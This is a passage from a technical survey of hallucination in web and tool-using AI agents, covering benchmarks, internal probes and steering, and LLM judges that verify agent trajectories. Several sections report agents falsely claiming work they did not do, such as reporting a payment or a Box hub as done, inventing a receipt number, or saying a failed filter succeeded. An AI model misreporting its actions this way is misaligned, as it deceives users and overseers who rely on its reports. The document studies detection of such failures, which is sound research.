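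A second language model has to judge the answers, because a snapshot may allow many correct actions and many wrong ones. The judge, also o4-mini, receives the model's thought and action with a description of the trap, and gives a score:

- 0 if the model acts on something invented or ignores the evidence
- 1 if its response is unclear, for example if it keeps scrolling in search of a field that isn't there
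- 2 if it recognises the problem and responds properly

The hallucination rate over a set C of snapshots is the share that score 0,

HR = (1/|C|) Σ 1[U(c) = 0],

where U(c) is the score on snapshot c and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 therefore counts as no hallucination. This is lenient towards a model that would have invented something one step later, but the method can't follow it that far.

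The table gives the rates in percent for three of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's goal is impossible on this page | 55.7 | 59.3 | 45.7 |
| The last action had no effect | 55.1 | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| Someone asks a question the agent can't answer | 49.6 | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| The agent has been repeating one action | 35.1 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
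| A pop-up offers something related to the task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| All snapshots, including two further groups | 41.6 | 33.9 | 29.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an average score of 0.488, with 41.6% of its answers scoring zero. The average apparently counts a score of 2 as 1 and a score of 1 as a half, which would mean that about 39% of the answers were sound and 19% were unclear.

The tasks in the first row come closest to testing for invented elements, because they often require a field or column that doesn't exist. GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than the much smaller Qwen model, although it did better overall. For a web agent, the separate rows are more useful than the overall figure, which also includes snapshots in which a programming agent accepts a user's wrong explanation of a bug.

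The researchers measured these rates at moments they picked because agents tend to go wrong there, so the rates don't measure the share of ordinary steps at which an agent invents an element or event. A model with a rate of 40% might complete most tasks without reaching any such moment.

### How far to trust the judge

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge, o4-mini, with human labels on 160 answers, chosen so that the three scores were about equally common. The judge gave the same score as the humans in 75.6% of cases, and in 78.9% of those that humans had scored 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly scored 89.5% of the answers in that last group. When o4-mini judged the same 160 answers again with some randomness in its output, it gave the same score as the first time in 82% to 85% of cases.

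So the judge misses about a fifth of the hallucinations. How often it sees one where there is none is not among the published figures, but errors of both kinds make models look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a 0 to 10% of the other answers. A model that hallucinates in 40% of snapshots would then get a measured rate of

0.789 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.376,

and a model that hallucinates in 20% would get 0.238. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to 14. A gap of two or three points between models in the published results therefore says little about which one invents less.

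Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives some newer figures for agents that call software tools, such as a weather service. Four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests. When the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%. These rates aren't comparable with those from MIRAGE-Bench, because the requests weren't chosen to induce errors and the count includes real tools that were wrong for the request. They do suggest that a low rate under familiar conditions may not hold when conditions change, as with the renamed commands in the previous section.

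### Predicting an invention before the agent writes it

All the methods so far require the agent to write something first. In a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, Aghzal and colleagues tried to detect a fabricated action from the model's internal state before it generated any text. The model had not been fine-tuned on web trajectories, yet 32.6% of its actions were not on its list of available actions. An instruction in capital letters had told it to output only actions from that list. The figure probably includes some miscopied entries as well as invented elements, because the program only checked whether the model's output matched an entry on the list.

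Their method relies on the fact that a language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one of these lists, h, and calculates a score

s = w · h + b.

The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b so that the score tends to be high before fabricated actions and low before valid ones. They trained probes on 1,433 actions, used 282 to compare settings and tested on the other 356. They put all steps from one attempt at a task in the same group. Attempts at different tasks on the same website could still be in different groups, so a probe may have done somewhat better in the test by relying on features of sites in its training data.

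At the last token of the input, before the model began its thought, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and can be read as a probability,

AUC = P(s_fabricated > s_valid).

Given one fabricated and one valid action chosen at random, the probe scores the fabricated one higher 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect probe 100%.

An AUC of 0.80 would still mean many false alarms. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores for fabricated and valid actions follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the fabricated actions would then also flag about 36% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 steps with the study's share of fabrications, the probe would raise about 506 warnings, 245 of them false. The probe might be accurate enough to decide when to run a slower check, but not to block actions outright.

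It is also unclear what the probe detects. Aghzal and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model has already committed to an invented action. The probe could instead be detecting difficult situations, such as a page with no obvious next step, in which the model is more likely to invent something later. Another of their tests is consistent with both interpretations. They removed the model's chosen action from the list at the first step and ran the model again. It then produced an action that wasn't on the list in 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the rest.

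The logit lens gives more direct evidence of what the model was about to output. It translates the numbers in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Before fabricated actions, the later layers converged on words like "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the word was often the Chinese for "search", followed by the English word. The model seems to have selected a generic step that would work on many websites, then written it as if this page offered it.

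### Steering the model back to the page

If the probe has found something that helps cause the invention, changing it should change the action. In steering, researchers alter the model's internal numbers while it runs. Aghzal and colleagues pushed them in the direction that the probe associates with valid actions,

h′ = h + αv, where v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖.

σ is the typical spread of each number in h across the training data, and it puts the probe's weights on the same scale as h. High scores indicate fabrication, so the minus sign reverses the direction to push h away from it. Dividing by the length means that α alone sets the strength of the push.

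The effect depended on where in the text they applied it. The output was a short thought followed by an action with several fields, one of which identified the element. The table shows the best probe at each position, all with α = 40.

| Where the push was applied | Fabricated actions that became valid | Valid actions that became fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| End of the input, before any output | 41.5% | 10.8% |
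| Start of the field that identifies the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the element's name | 46.3% | 19.4% |

With α = 80, the push in the middle row repaired nothing and spoiled 96.9% of the valid actions. At its best setting it worked well. If 32.6% of actions are fabricated and the push applies to every step, the share of invalid actions would fall to

0.326 × 0.146 + 0.674 × 0.070 ≈ 0.095,

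or a little under 10%. The test was small, though. Nearly all the published percentages fit a set of 41 fabricated actions, in which case 85.4% means 35 of them.

"Valid" only means that the new action was on the list. The action may be as arbitrary as GPT-5-nano's choices from a numbered list, and the published results don't show whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks. Another limitation is that steering worked best after the thought had been written. If the agent has already written that it will use an invented search box, steering may change the click to a real link, but the search box stays in the thought and in the history that later steps rely on. Steering earlier, when the thought could still change, repaired fewer than half of the actions.

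The direction was also partly specific to the layout of the action list, which was originally in JSON, a common data format. When Aghzal and colleagues used a numbered list instead, the same push repaired 58.1% of the fabricated actions, 27 percentage points less than with JSON, and still spoiled 7.0% of the valid ones. The probes also became much less accurate at predicting fabrication. A developer who trains a probe on one agent would therefore have to test it again after changing the format of the agent's action list.

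The researchers had less success when they looked for particular parts of the model that cause the inventions. They adjusted attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position. Earlier work on other tasks had suggested that strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers makes a model rely more on its input. The best of many combinations tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. This repaired 8.9% of the fabricated actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well spoiled 27.6% of the valid actions. The cause seems to be spread across much of the network, so there may be no single faulty part to correct.

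### A preference that comes before the page

Qi and colleagues found much the same pattern in agents that call tools, and they explain more specifically what the probe detects. They gave six models a set of requests without any list of tools and asked each model ten times which tool it would call. On average, between 61% and 78% of a model's ten answers named the same tool, so the models had a default choice before they were given a list of available tools.

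The models made few errors when the real list contained the favourite. They made more when it contained an equivalent tool under another name, with the largest increase on requests where the preference was strongest. A probe at the last token of the input distinguished the two situations with 85% to 87% accuracy. Among requests where the preference and the list conflicted, its score also predicted which ones would go wrong, with an AUC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Qwen-3.5-9B. Llama chose wrongly on 19.6% of the lowest-scoring fifth of these requests and 81.2% of the highest-scoring fifth.

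A web agent may invent a "Search" box because many sites have one. The model may predict the box before reading the page and fail to correct that prediction when the box isn't there. Researchers could test this by asking the agent for its next action without showing it the page, then checking whether its fabricated actions match those answers. Running the test before and after fine-tuning would show whether training on a teacher's trajectories strengthens such predictions.

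If this account is right, steering along a fixed direction has a weakness, because the correct choice changes with every list. Qi and colleagues tested LinSteer, a published steering method, after tuning it on the tools' original names. It reduced Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 15.1% with those names, but raised it from 50.4% to 54.2% when the right tool had a different name. Four other methods, three of them based on training, showed the same trade-off.

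Their own method uses the probe only to decide when to act. If the probe detects a conflict, a program strengthens the model's attention to the names and descriptions on the current list. This lowered the average error rate across six versions of the lists by 23.6 points. A similar method could strengthen a web agent's attention to the elements of the current page, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

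## Judging whole trajectories for unsupported claims

An agent's final answer can draw on any page it visited, so checking a single step can't show whether the answer is true. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice through the payment form and report the receipt number. The agent clicks a "Submit" button it invented, and nothing changes. It then answers that the payment went through, the receipt number is 4471, and it has saved a copy of the receipt. A program that looks for invented elements finds nothing wrong with this final step, because returning an answer is a valid command.

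A claim made at step t is unsupported if none of the observations o₀, …, oₜ or actions a₀, …, aₜ₋₁ supports it. A judge has to check every page the agent has seen up to that point to establish that it invented the number 4471, and every earlier action to establish that it never saved a receipt it claimed to have saved.

### Judges that believe the agent

A language model can read a whole trajectory much faster than a person. But the trajectory includes the agent's own thoughts, which may contain the claims that need checking.

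*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges work. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks as successes or failures, and twelve language-model judges then labelled the same trajectories. Most of the judges received the agent's thoughts and actions along with a view of the final page.

In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the one in the second row. A judge without screenshots accepted this claim. In another task, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning. A judge can also introduce a false claim that the agent never made. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent put it in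 the cart and reported only that it had found the right one, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

The main measure was precision, the share of approved trajectories that really succeeded. Among the language-model judges, one based on GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, and approved 83.1% of the real successes (its recall). If about 27% of the trajectories succeeded, as in the full collection, this judge wrongly approved about 13% of the failures. These mistakes still made up about 30% of its approvals because failures were much more common than successes.

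The judges appear to have relied heavily on the agent's account. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% with only the agent's thoughts and actions.

Two widely used judges each leave out a different part of the agent's output. The WebVoyager judge, built for the benchmark of the same name, receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge, built for Online-Mind2Web, receives the list of actions and the screenshots it rates as most relevant, but not the final answer, so that a false report of success can't mislead it. As a result, WebJudge also can't detect invented details in the answer, such as a made-up receipt number.

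### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues published the Universal Verifier in April 2026. It takes the screenshots, actions and final answer as input and prompts a language model with a series of narrow questions instead of requesting one overall verdict.

The verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, using only the task and not the trajectory. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. For the invoice, the rubric might give four points for making the payment and two for reporting the receipt number. It shouldn't include the payment date, because the user didn't ask for it. Some criteria, such as "if the card is declined, report this", count only if the condition holds. According to Rosset and colleagues, better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement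 during development.

The verifier then scores the agent against the rubric using only the text record of what the agent did. In the invoice example, this record contains a click and a statement that the payment was received, so the agent might get all six points.

Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each, so that it doesn't have to read dozens of images at once. An experiment by Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, supports this design. They always gave a judge the decisive screenshot, but its verdicts got worse as they added more images from the same trajectory. Adding meaningless images of the same length did not have this effect.

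When selecting screenshots for each criterion, the verifier can drop low-rated ones that come before highly rated ones. If it dropped the only screenshot that showed a price, a true statement about that price would look invented.

After extracting the evidence from the selected screenshots, the verifier scores the rubric again, this time trusting the screenshots over the agent's statements when they conflict. The invoice agent loses most of its points because the screenshots still show the form and no receipt number. Scoring twice helps because a model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account. A large difference between the two scores suggests a possible hallucination.

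The second pass can catch small errors. One agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the right paper but reported an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure, while the abstract gave 2.8%.

The verifier then looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart, and gives two results. The process score is

r = (points earned) / (points available),

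counted over the criteria that apply. If the invoice agent keeps one point for reaching the right form, its score is 1/6, or 0.17. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the user got what they wanted. The two can differ when something outside the agent's control goes wrong. If the payment service is down and the agent says so, it can get full marks for process, but the outcome is still a failure.

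Finally, the verifier lists each error with its type and the step where it happened. For a trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure took 65 calls to a language model.

### Contradiction, fabrication and omission

Rosset and colleagues list three faults: contradiction, fabrication, and omission, in which a claim rests on an incomplete search. They also describe two kinds of claim that a judge should accept. The table applies all five categories to payment tasks.

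| What the agent reports | What the screenshots show | Category | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The payment went through." | The form, unchanged after the click | Contradiction | No |
| "The receipt number is 4471." | No receipt number on any page | Fabrication | No |
| "Bank transfer is the cheapest way to pay." | Only the fee for bank transfers, because the agent never opened the page for cards | Omission | No |
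| "The form has no field for a discount code." | The whole form, without such a field | Supported inference from absence | Yes |
| "I paid the March invoice," without saying how it knows | "March" at the top of the paid invoice | Visual confirmation | Yes |

A judge can prove a contradiction from a single screenshot, but it has to check every screenshot before it can be sure that a claim is fabricated. The line between omission and supported inference is less clear, because it depends on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist". The judge has to decide that from its own background knowledge, which may be wrong.

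### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of trajectories, all from Microsoft's agent Fara-7B. In-house annotators labelled 140 of them. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, labelled the other 106, with at least two people labelling each trajectory. Four of the five authors work at Microsoft Research and one works at Browserbase, so the organisations that built the verifier also tested it.

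They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected if both sides handed out their labels at random, each at its usual rate. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the in-house set, the verifier's outcome matched the human label for 81% of trajectories. The published error rates imply that people approved about 58% and the verifier about 40%. Chance agreement would then be

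0.58 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.60 ≈ 0.48,

and kappa would be (0.81 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.63, close to the published 0.64.

The next table compares the verifier with the two older judges. A false positive is a failure that the judge approved, and a false negative is a success that it rejected.

| Judge and model | In-house: false positives | In-house: false negatives | In-house: κ | Browserbase: false positives | Browserbase: false negatives | Browserbase: κ |
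|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

Rosset and colleagues summarise this as false positive rates near zero, against at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and 22% for WebJudge. Those figures compare the Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2 with the older judges on older models. When all three use GPT-5.2, the gap is much smaller, although the Universal Verifier still has the fewest false positives and the highest kappa on both sets. Its results also depend on the model, and with GPT-4o it wrongly approved 36% of the in-house failures.

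The 1% is probably too optimistic. It is based on about 59 failures, and the lead developer had refined the verifier over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with human labels on this same set. The 8% on the Browserbase set is a better guide to new trajectories.

Even 8% can spoil a large share of the approvals when successes are rare. The published rates imply that about 17% of the Browserbase trajectories succeeded, which gives a precision of

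0.69 × 0.17 / (0.69 × 0.17 + 0.08 × 0.83) ≈ 0.64.

About a third of the trajectories the verifier approved may have been failures. A separate evaluation of the same set found a false positive rate of 4%, and its results would put precision at about 77%.

Another weakness of the Browserbase labels is that the verifier could influence them. Annotators first judged each trajectory on their own, then could change their label after seeing the verifier's verdict. The table uses the final labels. Against the first labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the trajectories that people had called successes. Two annotators working independently agreed at a kappa of 0.57. The paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds for kappa only after people had seen its verdicts. The verifier's false positive rate was low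 with either set of labels, at 5% against the first.

Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, but in other cases the verifier had clearly found a real mistake. One task asked for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the filters correctly, so an annotator trusted its answer, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results.

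An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on the judge. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between, since the Universal Verifier rejects about a third of real successes. If its error rates from the in-house set also applied to WebVoyager, the true rate would be about 55%.

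The study doesn't measure how well the verifier finds individual false claims, because the annotators labelled whole trajectories and scored rubrics but didn't mark which statements were unsupported. The study therefore didn't check the verifier's counts of hallucinations in particular agents against human labels.

Locating errors in a trajectory is harder than judging whether it succeeded. Wan and colleagues tested how well judges locate errors, using 278 difficult trajectories in which people had marked each of 5,634 steps as correct or wrong. The best judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and about half of the steps it flagged were wrong. The test didn't include the Universal Verifier, and a step can be wrong without involving a hallucination.

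### Precision since 2025

Several later judges have exceeded 70% precision on AgentRewardBench. The figures below come from Lù and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). *To Jev or Not to Jev* compares ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which give a probability instead of a written verdict.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
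| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| Language-model judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, a decision model | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| pplx-decider 1.2, a decision model | 77.4% | 70.7% |

Much of the gain in precision comes from stricter judging. When WebJudge approves a trajectory, it is right 82% of the time, but it rejects more than half of the real successes. SeekJudge-9B balances precision and recall better, but its F1 score, which combines the two, is 76.6, barely above the 75.9 of the GPT-4o judge from 2025. A strict judge is still useful for choosing training data, because accepting a failed trajectory does more harm there than discarding a successful one.

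Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Two experts who labelled the same trajectories agreed on 89.3% of them. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench lists as successes and considered eight of them failures. In one, the user asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one whose picture was a phone screenshot.

Judges have more room for improvement on newer tests. *OSReward* (2026) contains newly collected, human-labelled trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on it, all using the same Gemini model. The best judged 87.2% of all trajectories correctly, but only 70.4% of a harder subset.

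### Claimed actions, claimed outcomes and invented details

A verdict of failure doesn't identify what kind of claim was false. The categories in *Agent-Diff*, the business-software benchmark, are useful because each needs a different check. A judge can compare a claimed action, such as saving the receipt, with the list of actions. For a claimed outcome, such as a completed payment, the list isn't enough, because the agent may have clicked "Confirm Payment" without the payment going through. Parameter hallucination, another category, covers invented names, numbers, dates or addresses that the agent presents as fact, such as receipt number 4471. To detect one, a judge has to search for it in everything the agent received.

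In one case, Gemini 3 Flash opened a private conversation in the chat program Slack and received the conversation's identifier. Two steps later it used a different identifier and got an error because no such channel existed. The error exposed this parameter hallucination immediately, whereas an invented receipt number in a final answer causes no error.

Another case combines several false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub", a kind of shared collection, in the file storage service Box and add eight files to it. It tried a command for a different feature, got an empty reply, and then noticed that the only collection it could find was "Favorites". It still reported that it had created the hub, added all eight files and checked the result. The same model completed the task when its input included Box's instructions.

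*Agent-Diff* doesn't depend on a judge to detect this failure. It saves the contents of the service's database before and after the attempt and compares them:

Δ_added = T_after \ T_before,

where T is the set of entries in a table and the backslash means "without". No new hub appears in the difference, so the agent fails, whatever it wrote. The method also catches unwanted changes, since any change that the task doesn't explain counts as a failure. The comparison can't say whether the agent lied about its steps, however. For that, the benchmark uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, and its labels are less certain than the database comparison.

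*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks for agents that use software tools, gives its judge the agent's output and a log of the changes it made, but not the trajectory, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead the judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 labels. Each label covered a single criterion, which is easier to judge than a whole web task, so the figure isn't comparable with those above. Without the trajectory, the judge can't detect a false account of the agent's steps unless the change log contradicts it.

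### What screenshots leave out

A judge that works from screenshots can't check anything the screenshots don't show. An error message may disappear before the next screenshot, or an agent may edit a document that looks finished but was never saved. A payment form may show "Thank you" even though the bank later rejects the payment.

Sun and colleagues designed their verifier, VeriCUA, to gather evidence beyond the recording of the agent's run. After the agent stops, the verifier can take new screenshots, read files and query databases on the same machine. It investigates the agent's report of success and never accepts that report alone as confirmation that a requirement was met. A log entry showing that the agent tried to do something can't confirm that it worked either. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier gives no verdict.

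They tested this on phones, desktop computers and scientific software. An ordinary judge using the same model approved 15.4% to 27.9% of failed attempts, depending on the setting, while VeriCUA approved 5.4% to 13.9%. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. Part of the improvement comes from the 18% to 30% of attempts on which VeriCUA gave no verdict, which the researchers counted as rejections. But on phones, access to stored data let it decide more cases without approving more failures.

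VeriCUA's advantage was much smaller for web agents. On trajectories recorded in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, it had only the recordings. It was right in 82.7% of cases, against 81.3% for the next best judge, and in 23% of cases it had to fall back on a quick initial judgment. On other people's websites, a verifier normally can't read the database. After the agent has finished, the verifier could open the user's order history if it has permission to log in and the site provides such a page.

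Content missing from the recording can also make a true claim look false. An agent that reads accessibility trees may find a price below the visible part of the page. If the recording contains only screenshots of the visible part, a judge will find no support for the price and may call it a fabrication. To avoid this, developers need to save exactly what the agent received at each step and give it to the judge.

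## Does training on teacher reasoning make fabrication more common?

None of the studies in this section or the earlier ones tested this directly. A direct test would require training two students from the same base model on the same successful trajectories, one on the teacher's thoughts and actions and the other on the actions alone, then counting what both students and the base model made up on the same tasks. Some studies removed the thoughts but counted only completed tasks, while others counted hallucinations but compared models that differ in many other ways.

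Counting every false sentence would make thoughts look harmful even if they changed nothing. A student trained only on actions may write no thoughts, so a mistake about the page may not show until its final answer. On the payment form, two students that work from screenshots could click the same blank spot, and only the one that writes thoughts would mention a "Submit" button. A fairer count would cover the actions and final answers, which both students produce. The researcher could also show both students the same saved pages and ask what is on them.

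The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. With p for the average fabrication rate and d for the difference between two students, a common rule of thumb for the number of test steps each student needs is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d².

If one student fabricated in 10% of steps and the other in 15%, this gives 16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05² = 700 independent steps.

### Web agents trained without the thoughts

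*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* comes closest to this design. Its student, Qwen3.5-9B, learned from Gemini 3 Pro's successful trajectories in the A3-Synth dataset. The researchers also trained the same model on these trajectories with the thoughts shortened or removed. The table shows success on 381 tasks from the WebArena benchmark.

| Training data | Success |
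|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Actions with full thoughts | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Thoughts cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Thoughts cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
| Full thoughts from a teacher with a high thinking budget | 24.4% |

Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 7.9 points, or about 30 tasks. The drop is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Training without the thoughts improved the model's score by only 2.6 points.

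This result counts against the idea that teacher thoughts mainly confuse a student. It doesn't show that the student trained on thoughts fabricated less, since an agent can complete a task despite a false thought. The student trained without thoughts apparently also wrote none while it worked, so reasoning before each action may have helped the other student regardless of what the teacher's thoughts had taught it.

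Training on incomplete thoughts was worse than training on none. The original thoughts averaged about 1,000 characters, so both limits cut many of them off in the middle. The researchers suggest that the student learned to break off its own reasoning in the same way. If so, it copied a defect in the thoughts' form, but the study didn't test whether it copied false statements as readily.

### When the teacher thinks less

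Gemini 3 Pro, the teacher, has an adjustable thinking budget, which limits how much it reasons before it responds. With a reduced budget, its completion rate on its own tasks was 2.6 to 12.0 points higher on all six training sites. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did better with a reduced budget on two sites, worse on three and equally well on one.

The students differed far more than the teachers. The high-budget teacher's student reached 24.4%, which is 17 points below the reduced-budget teacher's student and also below the untrained model. The amount of data can't explain this gap. The study lists 15,351 training examples from Gemini 3 Pro at the high budget and 16,353 at the reduced budget, and a student trained on only 9,999 of the reduced-budget examples reached 40.2%.

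The high budget did not make the teacher's visible thoughts longer, so the result is not evidence that long thoughts mislead students. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of view and wrote down only a summary. The student would then have learned to state conclusions without the steps that led to them.

If so, the student is in a similar position to the one in the stock example, which had to report a label it couldn't see. But the teacher's hidden reasoning started from the same web page the student sees, so a capable student could in principle reach the same conclusion, though a small one might guess instead. The study didn't check the student's thoughts for guesses, and all the teachers it compared were Gemini models.

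### Reasons added to customers' clicks

*Beyond Believability* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence in favour of training on thoughts. Its data came from 31,865 sessions on a large shopping site and included customers' clicks and searches, but not their reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the reasons afterwards, based on each page and the action the customer took, a method called hindsight annotation.

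The researchers then trained six small models to predict a customer's next action, with and without these reasons. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real action exactly, including the element and any typed text. In a second test, scored by F1, the models predicted whether a session would end in a purchase or with the customer leaving.

| Model | Action accuracy, without reasons | Action accuracy, with reasons | Final outcome F1, without | Final outcome F1, with |
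|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53% | 11.88% | 22.88% | 28.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03% | 16.06% | 5.67% | 27.69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.13% | 7.53% | 10.44% | 15.08% |

When the training data included reasons, action accuracy rose in four models and fell in two, while outcome prediction improved in all six. Lu and colleagues write that removing the reasons hurt every model, but this is wrong for action accuracy by their own figures. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 11 points and the 7B version gained 0.6, which is too little to count as a difference on 932 test actions. The 1.5B model did far worse than the 3B model without reasons but better than it with them. Some of these scores may be due more to variation between training runs than to the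 reasons.

Most of the models still learned the actions when trained on reasons written after the fact, and those reasons sometimes helped a lot. The effect on fabrication is unclear. The best model's predictions were wrong 83% of the time, but a wrong prediction could be a click on a product that doesn't exist or a sensible click on a real product that the customer didn't choose. Every clickable element in the data had a unique name, so a program could tell these errors apart if the models' outputs were saved. The models were also imitating shoppers, not carrying out tasks for a user.

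### Hallucination counts for two agents

Rosset and colleagues did count hallucinations, using error reports from their Universal Verifier, but published counts for only two agents, Fara-7B and one based on GPT-5. The benchmarks were WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, a set of web tasks that Microsoft released with Fara-7B. The shares in the table are calculated from the published counts of all errors.

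| Benchmark | Hallucinations per trajectory, Fara-7B | Hallucinations per trajectory, GPT-5 | Share of all errors, Fara-7B | Share of all errors, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.82 | 0.42 | 41% | 40% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.91 | 0.40 | 29% | 25% |
| WebTailBench | 1.08 | 0.50 | 37% | 24% |

One attempt can contain several hallucinations, so a count of 1.08 doesn't mean that every attempt contained one. The counts include misread pages as well as complete inventions. Calls to commands that don't exist are counted in a separate category, which never exceeded 0.05 errors per attempt for either agent.

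Fara-7B, a student trained on teacher trajectories, hallucinated about twice as often as GPT-5. But GPT-5 is a much stronger general model, and it could choose from numbered marks drawn on the elements of each screenshot, while Fara-7B had to locate each element itself. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning to reason makes an agent hallucinate more. To isolate the effect of Fara-7B's training, Rosset and colleagues would have needed hallucination counts for the model it was built from.

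The share of errors that are hallucinations gives some idea of whether fabrication is a particular weakness of Fara-7B. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B also made about twice as many errors as GPT-5 in choosing items and executing tasks, so hallucinations made up the same share of both agents' errors. This suggests that Fara-7B is a weaker agent in general. On WebTailBench, however, it made slightly fewer execution and strategy errors than GPT-5 (0.99 against 1.05 per attempt) but more than twice as many hallucinations. This hints at a specific problem with fabrication, though it can't show whether the teacher's thoughts caused it.

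### Invented tools

The remaining studies don't involve web pages. The best controlled of them, *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), tests models that call software tools. Each request, such as one for the current time in Park Forest Village, requires a specific tool that the model doesn't have. In one test the model has no tools at all, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to admit that it can't answer. A model that hallucinates might call a clock function it made up and then make up the result, much as a web agent might invent a button and the page it leads to.

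Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, with the same data, rewards and settings. Only one version had to write a thought before acting.

| Training | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without thoughts | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
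| With thoughts | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is strong evidence that learning to reason before acting can increase fabrication. The model wrote its own thoughts and learned from rewards, so the result isn't evidence about training on a teacher's thoughts. The version with thoughts also learned the ordinary tasks much better. If those tasks nearly always included a suitable tool, learning them well might by itself make a model call tools more readily. Researchers could check this by comparing the two versions at a point in training where they scored equally on ordinary tasks.

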